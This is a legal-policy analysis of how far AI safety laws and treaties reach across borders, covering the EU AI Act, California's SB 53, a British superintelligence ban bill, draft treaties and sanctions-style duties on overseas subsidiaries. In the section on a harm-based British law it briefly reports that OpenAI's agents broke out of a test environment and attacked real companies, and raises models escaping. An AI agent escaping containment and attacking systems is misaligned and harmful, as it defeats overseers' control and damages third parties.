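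In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

### Castor in California and Europe

Suppose that Castor, the fictional developer, has its headquarters in California and sells the model in E, which is in the EU. B, C and D are outside both California and the EU. Castor Research in B trains the model on rented computers in C. The group's revenue exceeds $500 million, and the training run uses more than 10^26 operations.

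| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Castor Research trains the model in C | Castor must notify the Commission if it plans to sell in the EU | Castor is probably a frontier developer because it started the training. Castor Research is one on the face of the law |
| Staff use the model for nine months, on computers in D | Probably no duties apply to this use | Castor must assess the risks of internal use |
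| Castor sells access in E | Castor is the provider and owes the systemic-risk duties | Castor must also publish a transparency report for the release |

Renting out computers does not make the cloud operator in C the provider or the frontier developer. But the EU's security duty covers the physical infrastructure behind a model, so once Castor starts selling in E, it may have to improve security at its data centre in D, even though the EU has no authority over the site.

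If B were an EU member state, staff at Castor Research would be using the model in the EU during the nine months. That would fit one of Apollo Research's readings, and the company would have a much weaker case that the Act does not apply to it.

Now suppose Castor has its headquarters in France and California is only one of its markets. Castor still meets SB 53's definitions. After Castor's first sale there, California would have a reasonable argument for requiring a safety framework. Before that sale, Castor could argue that it had no connection to California, and the Supreme Court's reasoning in the pork case would support that argument.

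### South Korea, China and Angola

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Selling to Korean customers clearly meets this test. A company's internal use of a model abroad might meet it if that use harmed people in Korea, but a regulator would find this difficult to show in advance. Foreign AI companies above certain size thresholds must appoint a domestic agent if they have no address or office in Korea. The Act also requires safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

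China's rules reach less far. Its main regulations on generative AI, synthetic content and recommendation algorithms apply only to companies that provide those services within China, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq. The generative AI rules also exclude organisations that develop the technology but do not offer it to the public there. They would not cover a model that a Chinese company trained in Malaysia and kept for its own staff. If the company later offered the model to the public in China, the rules would apply to the service, wherever the chips were.

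A draft law in Angola would have the widest reach. According to iAfrica, it would cover AI systems built or run anywhere in the world if they affect Angola's public interest or "the rights of Angolan citizens". The article gives the example of a model trained in California, hosted in Ireland and used by an Angolan in Lisbon. Angola's jurisdiction in that case would depend only on the user's citizenship, a much weaker basis than a sale in Angola. iAfrica doubts that Angola could enforce the rule, but suggests that companies may comply to keep access to 36 million people. The article overstates the contrast with EU law, which it describes as limited to systems marketed or put into service in the EU, because EU law also covers systems whose output is used there.

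| Law | What links a developer to the law | Does it cover internal use abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model supplied in the EU, or a system's output used there | Rarely, without a link to EU staff, products or people |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 operations | Yes on its face, but courts may limit this |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No |
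| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users | Only if the use affects Korea |
| China's generative AI rules | A service for the public in China | No |
| Angola's draft | Effects on Angola's public interest or citizens' rights | Possibly, if those effects occur |

### Should selling a model bring in rules about its training?

The argument over market access has gone furthest in copyright. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models in the EU need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from training. *Recital 106* extends this to training in any country. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

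Copyright law normally applies country by country. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that copyright law mainly regulates training where it happens, while the AI Act depends on where the model is available. The recital is meant to connect the two, but recitals are not binding. Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* adds that the Act's binding article on copyright policies does not mention training abroad. The law firm doubts that EU copyright law can apply to such training, although it thinks the EU's Code of Practice might allow "quasi-regulation through the back door".

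That code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) is therefore wrong to say that companies must follow the whole code to enter the EU market.

Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues that Britain should not copy the EU. He thinks applying British copyright law to training abroad would fit badly with international law and with the territorial character of copyright. He considers the EU's approach legally uncertain and possibly ineffective. He also expects such a rule to discourage investment in Britain and restrict access to advanced AI there. That last argument is stronger for Britain than for the EU, because a developer loses less by staying out of a smaller market.

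The main objection to territorial rules is that they are easy to avoid. EAPIL's *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (2025) explains that the EU's usual choice-of-law rule applies the copyright law of the place where a model is trained. Developers can therefore train in a country with lenient law and sell the model in the EU. Yew and colleagues list this among the ways companies could obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They also suggest that a company could put a human decision-maker abroad between an AI system and its European users, then argue that only the human's decision had entered the EU.

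Their examples mostly come from other areas of law, because they found little evidence of companies avoiding the AI Act in these ways. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. Saving €400,000 would hardly justify moving abroad, since it is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but avoiding large copyright costs might.

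*Location Is All You Need*, an article in a Columbia University journal, suggests an alternative to regulating foreign training directly, in which copyright law could focus on what a model produces instead of the data used to train it. It also compares the problem with patent law, where international treaties have settled how far a country's rules reach imported products made by a patented process.

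Regulating outputs works less well for safety than for copyright. A court can compare a generated picture with a protected one and award damages, but if a model has helped someone build a weapon, the harm may be done before a court sees the output. Regulators therefore have a better reason to ask for testing before a model is sold. Such testing is also easier to defend than a copyright rule applied to training abroad, because it concerns a product that people in the regulating country will use. Shemtov's objection applies more strongly to a rule that forbids a certain kind of training abroad, because the host country may have chosen to allow that training, just as it may allow the copying.

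A market condition also does not bind a developer that stays out of the market. The EU may be able to accept that for copyright, since a model that no one sells in Europe gains no advantage over European competitors. It is a bigger problem for safety, because a model that only staff in another country use could still cause harm in Europe if thieves stole it or if it broke into computers there.

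## What territorial reach do proposed AI bills and treaties have?

Some politicians and campaigners want to forbid the most dangerous AI development, whether or not anyone sells the result. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to do this in Britain, which he called the first of its kind in any G7 parliament, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. It would apply only in Britain, and its supporters hope a treaty will cover the rest of the world. A treaty also has to specify which people and places each country is responsible for.

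### Which work abroad would the British ban cover?

Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because this definition is based on what a system could do to Britain, a system in Texas or Shenzhen could meet it.

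The offences are much narrower. It would be a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, to help someone else develop one, or to deploy or operate one. A further offence covers automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each main stage. Under section 38, an offence requires activities "carried out in the United Kingdom", and nobody, including a British company, commits one "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom".

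Many projects would be split between Britain and other countries. The draft treats activities as British if "a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place in Britain, but it does not define "substantial". Computing is only one of the four kinds of step, so a developer probably could not avoid the ban just by renting machines abroad. For example, the ban would probably still apply if researchers in London designed a model and ran its training remotely on computers in Norway.

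Foreign companies can also commit the offences. Anyone who directs, controls or "materially influences" work in the UK counts as doing that work there. A court could look at who approved or paid for the work, who assigned the staff and computers, and who set the technical goals. Google could not avoid responsibility for a project at DeepMind, its London subsidiary, by pointing out that DeepMind is a separate company.

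This rule does not work in the other direction. A British parent that directs a project in Norway is not directing activities in the UK, so prosecutors would have to show that its own decisions in London were a substantial part of the organisational steps. They might succeed if managers in London ran the project from day to day, but the case would be weak if the board had only approved a budget.

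| Case | Would the draft's offences apply? |
|---|---|
| An American parent directs prohibited research at its London subsidiary | Yes, to both companies |
| Staff in London design a model and train it on rented computers in Norway | Probably |
| A British company's Norwegian subsidiary plans and does all the work in Norway | No |
| The same subsidiary works under daily direction from London | Possibly, to both companies |
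| A foreign developer runs a superintelligence abroad for customers in Britain | Unclear, because the draft does not define deploying or operating |

A company that broke the main ban could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft refers to the turnover of the "person" who committed the offence and does not mention the rest of the group. A research subsidiary with little revenue of its own would therefore face a much smaller maximum fine than its parent, which gives prosecutors a good reason to charge both. (California avoids this problem when it decides who is a large developer, because it counts affiliates' revenue.)

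The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model and "any copy, derivative, or backup", with no exception for copies abroad. The court could order a convicted company to hand over files from a foreign data centre, but British officials could not collect them there.

### Computing power and emergency orders

The draft regulates computing power through the companies that produce, supply, distribute, control or make it available in the United Kingdom, and never uses the term "data centre". It would cover only companies that the Home Secretary chose to designate, one by one, starting with those that provide a large share of the national supply. A designated company would have to record who its customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as it knows, what they use it for.

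An American cloud company with British sites could clearly be on the list, but it is less clear whether it would have to report on its sites in other countries. The draft requires a return on the provider's "total capacity" and a register of its customers, and does not restrict either to Britain. Read literally, the draft would require Amazon to tell the Home Office about its computers in Virginia and Malaysia. Amazon would no doubt reply that the bill's stated purpose is to monitor these resources "within the United Kingdom". Section 38 does not settle this, because it limits only offences, and a failure to report leads to a civil penalty.

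The emergency powers have a similar gap. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity if one of its AI systems was close to posing a material risk to British security, even if the company had broken no rule. As written, this power could apply to a model in Texas. But disobeying the order would be an offence only if the activities were in the UK, so a developer with no British operations could ignore it.

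The draft relies on preparation and diplomacy to address development entirely abroad. The government would have to plan for a superintelligence built "within or outside the United Kingdom", including how the armed forces and intelligence services would respond, and rehearse the plan every six months. It would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial talks at least twice a year.

### Jersey, Gibraltar and the other territories

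The extent clause reads in full, "This Act extends to the whole of the United Kingdom." That covers England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, but not the Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) or overseas territories such as Gibraltar and Bermuda. There is no permissive extent clause, so ministers could not add them later by order. Parliament would have to pass another act, or the territories could make their own laws.

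The draft therefore treats Gibraltar like a foreign country such as Norway. A local company that did prohibited training entirely at the large data centre planned in Gibraltar would commit no offence under the act, but people who ran the project from London might.

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the text, so the omission of a permissive extent clause is probably deliberate. A campaign group might well want to avoid arguing with a dozen small governments over a bill that is already unlikely to pass. But the clause would have committed nobody to anything, and would have let ministers act quickly if a developer moved to one of the territories.

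### The bill in Parliament

Sobel presented the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation. His speech was also about Britain. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he warned of a superintelligence "developed within the UK's borders" and "stationed inside our data centres".

The version presented to Parliament seems to be very close to ControlAI's draft. The definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The change makes no legal difference, but it suggests that someone edited the text before Sobel presented it, so the territorial clauses may have changed too.

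The government refused to back the bill, saying a ban was not the "right approach", but left open narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further because it lacked the government's backing and private members' bills rarely become law.

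Burnham has since moved closer to Sobel's view of the danger, though not of the remedy. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he told a parliamentary committee at the end of November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for this "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Negotiators would still have to decide whether a government is responsible for its companies' work in other countries.

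### An American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress later in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would ban superintelligence and stop developers from training or modifying any system above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Developers also could not deploy unreleased systems during the pause. Both chambers have sent the bill to committee, and it has little chance of passing in the Republican-majority Congress.

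The bill would have the government seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence outside the United States, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The ban itself would probably apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly extended it abroad, so a developer could try to continue training in Norway or Abu Dhabi if the export controls let it have the chips there.

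### What the draft treaties cover

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, accepts that a national law cannot prevent another country from building a superintelligence. Mynet reports his view that only international agreements can. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* proposes starting with agreements between pairs of countries.

Miotti had already published a draft treaty with Akash Wasil in 2023. Its main rule was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. The cap would bind only the countries that joined, because a treaty generally creates no duties for states that have not consented to it. If the United States joined and an American company's subsidiary trained a model above the cap in a country that had not, the host would have no duty under the treaty to stop it. It would fall to the United States to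 act against the parent company, and whether the treaty required this would depend on how it defined each party's responsibilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Each party would have to prevent the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions". "Borders" clearly refers to territory. "Jurisdictions" could mean other places where the state has legal authority, such as its ships, or anyone the state may lawfully regulate, including its citizens and companies abroad. The first reading of "jurisdictions" seems more natural, because people usually speak of conduct "within" a place. On that reading, a party could let its own companies develop superintelligence in a country outside the treaty without breaching this obligation.

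The phrase also leaves unclear whether dependent territories are covered. Greenland is arguably within Denmark's jurisdiction, but a Danish government that wanted to exclude it could point to Greenland's separate legislature. The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids this kind of argument by letting states specify which territories it covers.

A separate MIRI team, Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposed a more detailed agreement in November 2025. As first published, it would create a coalition led by the United States and China and ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The coalition would check compliance by tracking AI chips and monitoring how owners use them. A company's nationality would matter less inside the coalition, because each country would have to allow monitoring of the chips on its territory, whoever owned them.

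Members would try to keep chips out of countries outside the coalition and put pressure on their governments, with force as a last resort. That is a very heavy response to something a company's home state could sometimes handle by prosecuting the company. If an American company were behind a training run in a non-member country, the US government could fine the company much more easily and safely than it could threaten the host country. Such an agreement should therefore also require members to control their own companies abroad.

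In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would allow training runs above a computing threshold only if developers accepted audits of their models, security and internal management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were too high.

Audits are harder when a company is spread across several countries. The fictional company Castor has its managers in country A, its researchers in B and its rented computers in C, so auditors could not examine all three in any one country. If all three countries had joined the treaty, their institutes could divide the work. If C had not joined, A's institute could still order Castor to stop, but nobody could insist on examining the site in C.

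Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (2025), modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would not need to bind foreign subsidiaries directly, because any country that wanted to import chips for their data centres would have to regulate frontier AI itself. It would have less effect on chips that a country already had or could get from smugglers. Its drafters would also have to decide whether Britain's certificate covered shipments to Gibraltar. If it did, a developer could use the certificate to get chips for Gibraltar even if British AI law did not apply there.

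### Jurisdiction, control and nationality in the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) deals with these questions more carefully than the phrase "borders and jurisdictions". Article I requires each party to destroy chemical weapons in any place under its "jurisdiction or control", a standard phrase in arms control. Article VII then sets out what each party's own law must do:

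- It must prohibit people and companies from doing the forbidden things "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction".
- The state must not permit those activities in "any place under its control".
- Its criminal law must cover forbidden activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

Jurisdiction here means legal authority, while control means actual power over a place. For example, Cuba has sovereignty over Guantánamo Bay, but the United States has control. Without the word "control", a government could claim that a foreign base or an occupied area was another country's responsibility.

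"Control" has a different meaning in company law, and someone drafting an AI treaty could easily confuse the two. Article VII is about a state's control of a place. Even if Google controls a subsidiary that runs a data centre in Malaysia, the United States does not control the building. Copying the phrase into an AI treaty would help with military bases and probably with some dependent territories, but not with subsidiaries.

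The nationality rule would help more, though it also has a gap. "Natural persons" are human beings, so the convention requires each state to punish its citizens for chemical weapons work abroad, but lets it choose whether to punish its companies. Under the same rule in an AI treaty, American engineers who did forbidden training in a non-member country would be committing a crime under American law, but their employer could replace them with engineers from elsewhere and continue the training. An AI treaty would also need to cover companies formed under a party's law, and probably the foreign companies they control.

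A treaty might leave out the nationality rule because some legal systems rarely prosecute citizens for what they do abroad, and the evidence would often be in a country that refused to help. It can also be hard to tell who is guilty. Unlike a chemist making a nerve agent, who knows what it is, an engineer who maintains part of a computing cluster may not know how large a training run is or what the model will be able to do. A treaty could address this problem by punishing only people who knowingly took part, or only those in charge.

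The rule would also matter less if nearly every country joined, as they have with the chemical weapons ban, because a developer would have few places outside the agreement to go. It would matter more for an AI agreement that began with a handful of countries.

Even the convention's careful wording does not automatically create national law in a state's territories. Britain, for example, used separate orders to extend its chemical weapons legislation to its overseas territories.

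### A British law based on harm in Britain

A group of Oxford researchers has proposed a narrower British law than Sobel's. It would cover companies whose AI systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Otherwise, Britain would rely on assurances from regulators abroad.

This adapts the effects principle to safety. The words "could have" allow a regulator to act before any harm occurs, which the usual formula leaves uncertain. The company's nationality and the location of its computers don't matter, so a foreign subsidiary would be covered in its own right if its model was dangerous enough. A model that a company used only internally could be covered too, although a regulator would have to explain how it might harm people in Britain. That has been easier to explain since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked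 real companies.

The test might be too broad. If a capable model could foreseeably escape or be stolen, the law could cover almost every frontier developer in the world. Much would depend on how a regulator interpreted "substantial". A computing threshold would be cruder, but a developer would know before training whether it applied.

Relying on foreign regulators would keep the British authority's work manageable and avoid duplicate tests, but it requires a regulator abroad that knows enough to give an assurance. The European Commission usually has no authority over a model that stays inside an American company. The US federal government has a voluntary process for examining models before release, so it may have nothing to report about a developer that declines to take part. California will have the developers' own summaries of their internal risks, which are not the same as an assurance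 from a regulator who has checked. For the American developers that matter most, Britain would probably have to apply its own law or accept what the developers say.

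## Should duties follow a company into its overseas subsidiaries?

Britain has little power over a laboratory in California, but the United States can fine its parent company and question the parent's managers. A home state can use the same power to regulate a group's foreign subsidiaries. Governments have already tried this in sanctions, employment and anti-money-laundering law. Their rules range from directly banning certain conduct by the subsidiary to requiring the parent to try its best, and some of the bans have caused serious diplomatic disputes.

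### Four existing designs

US sanctions on Iran are the strictest of the four. Section 560.215 of eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) bars foreign companies "owned or controlled by a United States person" from doing business with Iran, knowingly or with reason to know, that an American company could not do itself. If a subsidiary breaks the ban, its American owner faces civil penalties. The section makes exceptions for a gas project in Azerbaijan and for American intelligence work, but not for a subsidiary whose own government wants the trade to go ahead. A subsidiary can also apply for a licence.

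Few American sanctions apply to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and TURBOFAC's *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* describes the Iran programme as the only one under that act that extends most of its prohibitions to American-owned foreign companies. The Cuban embargo, which rests on an older law, also covers subsidiaries. The usual definition of a "US person" includes an American company's foreign branches, which are legally part of the company, but not its foreign subsidiaries.

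The Iran rules had the same gap until 2012. In the early 2000s Halliburton, an American oil services company, worked in Iran through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Dubai. When Congress closed the gap, it gave parent companies about six months to avoid the penalties by selling such subsidiaries or ceasing to do business with them.

Even the ordinary sanctions programmes restrict what the parent does. A rule in the Ukraine-related sanctions, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 589.215*, bars Americans from approving, financing, facilitating or guaranteeing a foreign company's deal if they could not lawfully make the deal themselves. The subsidiary can still make the deal if no American helps. This gives head office a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's decisions, whereas an AI safety regulator would want it involved. But a foreign AI laboratory often depends on its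 parent for money, computing power and existing models, so a ban on helping could stop a lot of forbidden training.

Title VII, the American employment discrimination law, is milder. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to American employers abroad. The judgment, on FindLaw, points out that the statute gave no basis for distinguishing American employers from foreign ones, so a broad reading would have imposed American rules on foreign companies in their own countries. Congress supplied the distinction later that year. Under U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–1. Exemption*, if an employer controls a foreign company, the law presumes that the employer itself engaged in the company's discriminatory practices. Courts decide whether there is control by looking at four things:

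- how far the two companies' operations are connected
- whether they share management
- whether one office controls labour relations for both
- whether they have common ownership or financial control

The same section contains the foreign-law defence, which excuses an employer only when local law prevents compliance, not when it merely allows the discrimination. Under an AI law with the same defence, a subsidiary would still have to test its models in a country with no testing rules, but it would not have to send the results abroad if local secrecy law forbade it. The weakness is that a host government could pass a law just to create the excuse, and the developer might lobby for one.

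The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under FATF (2012), national law should require banks and other financial groups to apply the home country's rules in their branches and majority-owned subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules, "to the extent that host country laws and regulations permit". If host law does not permit this, the group should still take other measures to manage the risk and inform its home supervisor. If those measures are not enough, the supervisor should consider further action, which can include asking the group to close its operations in that country.

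FATF has also strengthened its rules on sharing information within a group. An older version of the standard, reproduced in CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 18*, called for policies on such sharing. The current version adds that group compliance staff should receive customer, account and transaction information from subsidiaries when they need it. The AI equivalent would be a right for the parent's safety team to see a subsidiary's test results and incident logs.

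The European Union has the weakest of the four designs. Since June 2024, Article 8a of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014) has required companies subject to the EU's Russia sanctions to "undertake their best efforts to ensure" that foreign entities they own or control do not undermine those sanctions. The EU has a similar rule for Belarus. McCann FitzGerald's *EU Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* explains that the subsidiaries are not directly subject to EU law, and that the European Commission encourages parent companies to make the same efforts for other sanctions, although the law doesn't require it.

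The Commission's guidance makes the duty stronger than it sounds. According to Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Adopts Guidance Clarifying ‘Best Efforts’ Obligations under EU Sanctions* (2024), a parent must know what its subsidiaries do and take every "feasible" step to block deals that undermine the sanctions. If a subsidiary makes goods with intellectual property from the parent, the parent must stop it from using that property to supply Russia, even if the transfer happened before the sanctions. What is feasible depends partly on the parent's actual control and on whether the subsidiary's staff could face prosecution in their own country. A parent that lost control through its own reckless decisions cannot use the loss as an excuse.

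Guidance from August 2025 adds that the parent is not liable if local law prevents the subsidiary from complying, though McDermott's *EU & UK sanctions update, Q3 2025* (2025) warns of important qualifications. None of this guidance is legally binding, as Akin Gump's *Extraterritorial Application of EU Sanctions Targeting Russia?* notes, so a court could take a narrower view.

| Design | Who owes the duty? | Which foreign companies? | What if host law conflicts? |
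|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions on Iran | The subsidiary, with penalties for its American owner | Those in which the owner has half the equity, a board majority or other control | No general exemption, but the company can seek a licence |
| Title VII | The controlling employer | Those that meet the four-part control test | The employer has a defence |
| FATF standard | The financial group | Branches and majority-owned subsidiaries | The group takes other measures and tells its supervisor, who may ask it to leave |
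| EU best efforts | The parent | Those it owns by half or more, or controls | The parent does what is feasible |

### When host governments fought back

The best-known early conflict began when Berliet, a French manufacturer that wanted to export truck trailers to China, ordered them from Fruehauf-France, a French company with a majority of American shareholders. The United States had an embargo on China at the time. After American officials began investigating, the American side of the group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the order.

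Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract. Several people at Fruehauf-France resigned, including its French president, Raoul Massardy. He and the other French directors took the American directors to court. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the commercial court found that Berliet accounted for 40% of the company's export business, that cancelling could cost more than 5 million francs in damages, and that over 600 employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. The court ordered Fruehauf-France to complete the order and put a temporary administrator in charge to make sure it did.

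The Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in May 1965, putting the company's interests ahead of the personal interests of its shareholders, even those in the majority. The US Treasury then accepted that the American parent no longer controlled Fruehauf-France and could not be blamed for the delivery, so a rule based on control stopped working once a local court took that control away.

A much larger dispute followed in 1982, over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Ronald Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Many of these companies had already signed contracts.

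European governments were furious. They wanted the gas and the work, and pointed out that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. The European Community argued that the ban broke international law, and cited the Barcelona Traction judgment to show that the subsidiaries were not American. Britain used its 1980 Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid several companies from obeying the American rules. France ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When the first compressors left for the Soviet Union in August, the US Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from receiving American goods and technology.

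A Dutch court also considered the question. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell geophones (instruments that detect vibrations in the ground) to a French buyer, for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor said the American ban prevented it from delivering. In September 1982 the District Court in The Hague considered the grounds on which the United States might regulate the sale and rejected them all. The United States could not rely on the nationality principle, because Sensor was Dutch. The sale did not threaten American security in the way the protective principle requires, and it had no direct and unlawful effect in the United States. The court ordered Sensor to deliver.

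Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982, announcing that the allies had agreed on a tougher approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France promptly denied joining any such agreement. The ban on subsidiaries had lasted about five months and had not stopped the pipeline.

Since then, several governments have prepared for such disputes by adopting blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. Canada passed one in the 1980s and later used it against the American embargo on Cuba. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves to comply with the embargo, then put them back after the Canadian government began to investigate. The EU adopted its own statute in 1996, in response to American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya. China's commerce ministry gave itself similar powers in 2021.

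In 2018, after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU added more American sanctions to its list, including the regulations that contain section 560.215. A German subsidiary of an American company could then break American law by selling to an Iranian customer, or break EU law by refusing to sell because of the American ban without the Commission's permission.

In practice, companies tend to worry more about losing American business. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in 2021, after Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary ended its contracts with Iran's Bank Melli. The group made about half its revenue in the United States. The court held that the blocking statute could apply even without a specific American order, but that judges must consider whether enforcing it would cause the company disproportionate losses. Blocking statutes therefore don't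 necessarily free a subsidiary from its home state's rule, and can force it to disobey one government or the other.

### Would an AI safety duty cause the same trouble?

All three companies in these disputes had promised goods to a customer, and the American rules forced them to break that promise. Each therefore had a customer who could sue it, and the local loss was obvious. The host governments also disagreed with the policy behind the rules. France had recognised Communist China in 1964, a year before the Fruehauf judgment, and most of Western Europe wanted Soviet gas.

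A subsidiary required to test a model can usually do so and still deliver what it promised, perhaps a few weeks late. Its host government may resent foreign interference, but is unlikely to insist that a powerful model go untested. Most testing duties would therefore resemble the anti-bribery laws or supply-chain rules that other states have largely tolerated.

Reporting and auditing are more likely to cause conflict with the host country. If its army uses the model, the government there may not want an American or Chinese regulator to read about the model's failures. Data protection and trade secrecy laws may also restrict what the subsidiary can send abroad. These conflicts are usually narrow enough for a foreign-law defence to cover, since the subsidiary could withhold a few documents and still run the tests.

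A ban on training is much closer to the pipeline embargo. An American law might order a local subsidiary to abandon a new model that the host government has helped fund and believes is safe or vital to its own security. An order to shut down a model that local hospitals or banks already use could be worse, because the damage would be immediate and a judge could easily reason as the French court did in 1965. Host courts might be more sympathetic to such orders if the model plainly endangered their own country, but the home state would need evidence that it could share.

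### Automatic cover or opt-in?

The best argument for automatic cover is that a parent usually makes the decisions a safety duty is meant to influence. It sets the budget, decides how large a training run will be and can replace managers who object. The same argument could support regulating only the parent, which works for decisions made at head office but less well for problems that local staff have kept from head office, such as a failed test or a break-in.

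Models are also easy to move within a corporate group. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a group could copy to another country in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A home state could regulate transfers, for example by requiring tests before a model enters the country, but that would miss a model that stays on the subsidiary's computers while engineers at head office use or work on it remotely.

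Opt-in cover would also encourage developers to restructure. If the duty applied only to subsidiaries that a regulator had listed, a developer could form a new one for its next training run within days, while the regulator might need months to notice and list it. Halliburton's work in Iran shows that large companies do use subsidiaries in this way when the law does not cover them. Although a laboratory with hundreds of researchers cannot move so quickly, the company that formally carries out a training run may need little more than a contract with a cloud supplier.

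Automatically covering overseas subsidiaries, however, can override a choice that belongs to the host state. Its legislature may have debated a kind of research and decided to allow it, and its citizens did not elect the foreign legislators who now forbid it. In a small country whose main AI employer is American, this would let Washington set a good deal of national policy. A foreign-law defence helps only if the host is willing to make compliance illegal. The intrusion seems modest for testing, which also benefits the host, but the objection is serious for a training ban. A treaty that the host has joined would be a much better basis for such a ban.

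Duplicate duties are a practical problem because a London laboratory with an American parent and European customers might have to run similar tests for three authorities. Banks handle overlapping rules by following the stricter one, according to guidance reproduced by Better Regulation. This is easy when one country requires records for five years and another for seven, but harder with AI tests, which can differ in kind. One authority might want to see the model without its safeguards, while another considers such a version too dangerous to share. The home regulator could accept the host's tests where they are good enough, but someone would still have to compare the two countries' tests.

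The last objection is that covered subsidiaries would lose out to local rivals. If testing costs a few million dollars and a training run costs hundreds of millions, the disadvantage is small, and rivals that sell in the same large markets face similar duties. The objection is stronger against a ban, because the researchers could resign, join a local company and continue the project, leaving the home state with less influence and the world no safer.

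The parent might also sell the subsidiary. Congress allowed American companies to leave Iran this way because it wanted to end American involvement. An AI safety law aims to prevent harm, and a laboratory that keeps its staff and weights is just as dangerous under a new owner. The law should therefore cover the sale too, for example by requiring the group to keep or delete the weights of any model that has not passed its tests.

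### What counts as control?

Majority ownership is the easiest test to apply, since a regulator can often check it in a share register. The exact wording matters when two companies each own half of a subsidiary. The EU's sanctions guidance used to count an owner only if it held more than 50%, so neither company counted. DLA Piper's *Changes to the EU Sanctions Best Practices* explains that the threshold is now 50% or more, as in American practice, so both now count.

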